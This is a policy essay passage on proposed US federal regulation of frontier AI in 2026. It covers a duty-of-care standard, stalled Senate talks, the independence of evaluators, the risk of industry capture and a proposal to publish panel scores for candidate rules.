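A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm but doesn't specify which ones. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a version of this duty for the most advanced models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could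 challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

Reuters reported a few days later that the proposal would let the commerce secretary ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean.

When models change quickly, a duty of care has clear advantages over a fixed rule because it covers dangers the drafters did not foresee, and a company cannot comply by ticking off an outdated list. But compliance is hard to check, and the threat of lawsuits is a poor deterrent to catastrophe. A company worth $200 billion can lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $200 billion one, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. The secretary's power to demand proof beforehand would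 probably matter more than any damages awarded later.

Britain's system of relevant good practice offers a way to define "reasonable" gradually. An American agency could begin by recognising practices such as two-person approval for copying weights, and add others as evidence accumulates. This would suit people who want to start with principles, while giving those who want rules now something firm from the start.

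The Senate has not reached that point. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. In November, Cruz, who chaired the committee, told WFTV that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

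#### Pay for the missing evidence

Funding trials of filters or comparisons of testing methods can improve a rule's score on evidence and sometimes on agreement. Funding helps much less with stability, because developers will keep changing their models. Governments should therefore first fund research on questions that a known experiment would settle and whose answers would still apply to later models.

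Khan criticises OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law because it relies on things that don't exist yet, including evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors. She warns that Congress could quickly override state laws and then spend years building the federal system meant to replace them. One remedy is to apply the if-then idea to the law itself, so that state rules lapse only after the federal agency has published working methods and has the staff to use them.

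### Who should judge?

How much a bad score matters is mostly a political question, unlike the scoring itself, which is mostly factual. A legislature should decide how to combine the criteria before it sees the scores, because changing the weights can reverse the ranking. Otherwise, everyone with a favourite rule will argue for the weights that help it.

Congress hasn't decided which of its members should do this. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, while Cruz thinks taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

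The factual job needs specialists. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the standards, with testing by government and independent experts and an audit before release. Anthropic's draft bill would rely on private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition isn't enough, because evaluators would still depend on the companies for work, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

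Khan thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. She accepts that the government lacks the necessary access, methods and talent but thinks it could acquire them. Until it does, it will have to borrow expertise from the companies. This creates a risk of industry capture, in which the regulator gradually comes to see the problem as the companies do.

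Companies are already writing much of the material that lawmakers work from. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock, who called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but lawmakers need someone without a stake in it to compare it with the alternatives, as Bullock did.

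Secrecy makes that harder. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, according to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. The Senate published no comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg objected at the time and believe the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills. That is hard to prove, since many bills fail after public hearings too, but outsiders can't correct misleading claims they never hear. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, so he will have another chance to hold the hearings in public.

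Agencies that can change their rules quickly are especially exposed to capture. Khan argues that an agency with discretion to update its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party, which will usually be a developer. American law usually guards against this by requiring agencies to publish a proposed change, invite comments and give reasons for the final decision. That process may be too slow for a rule that models outgrow in a year. An agency could instead make an urgent change immediately, and the change would expire after six months unless the agency had completed the full public process by then.

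The scores should be public too. Two panels could score each proposed rule separately, and no panel member could work for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Developers would submit their evidence in public, and the agency would publish both sets of scores with the panels' reasons. If one panel gave a rule 2 for evidence and the other gave it 0, lawmakers would know which claim to investigate before voting.
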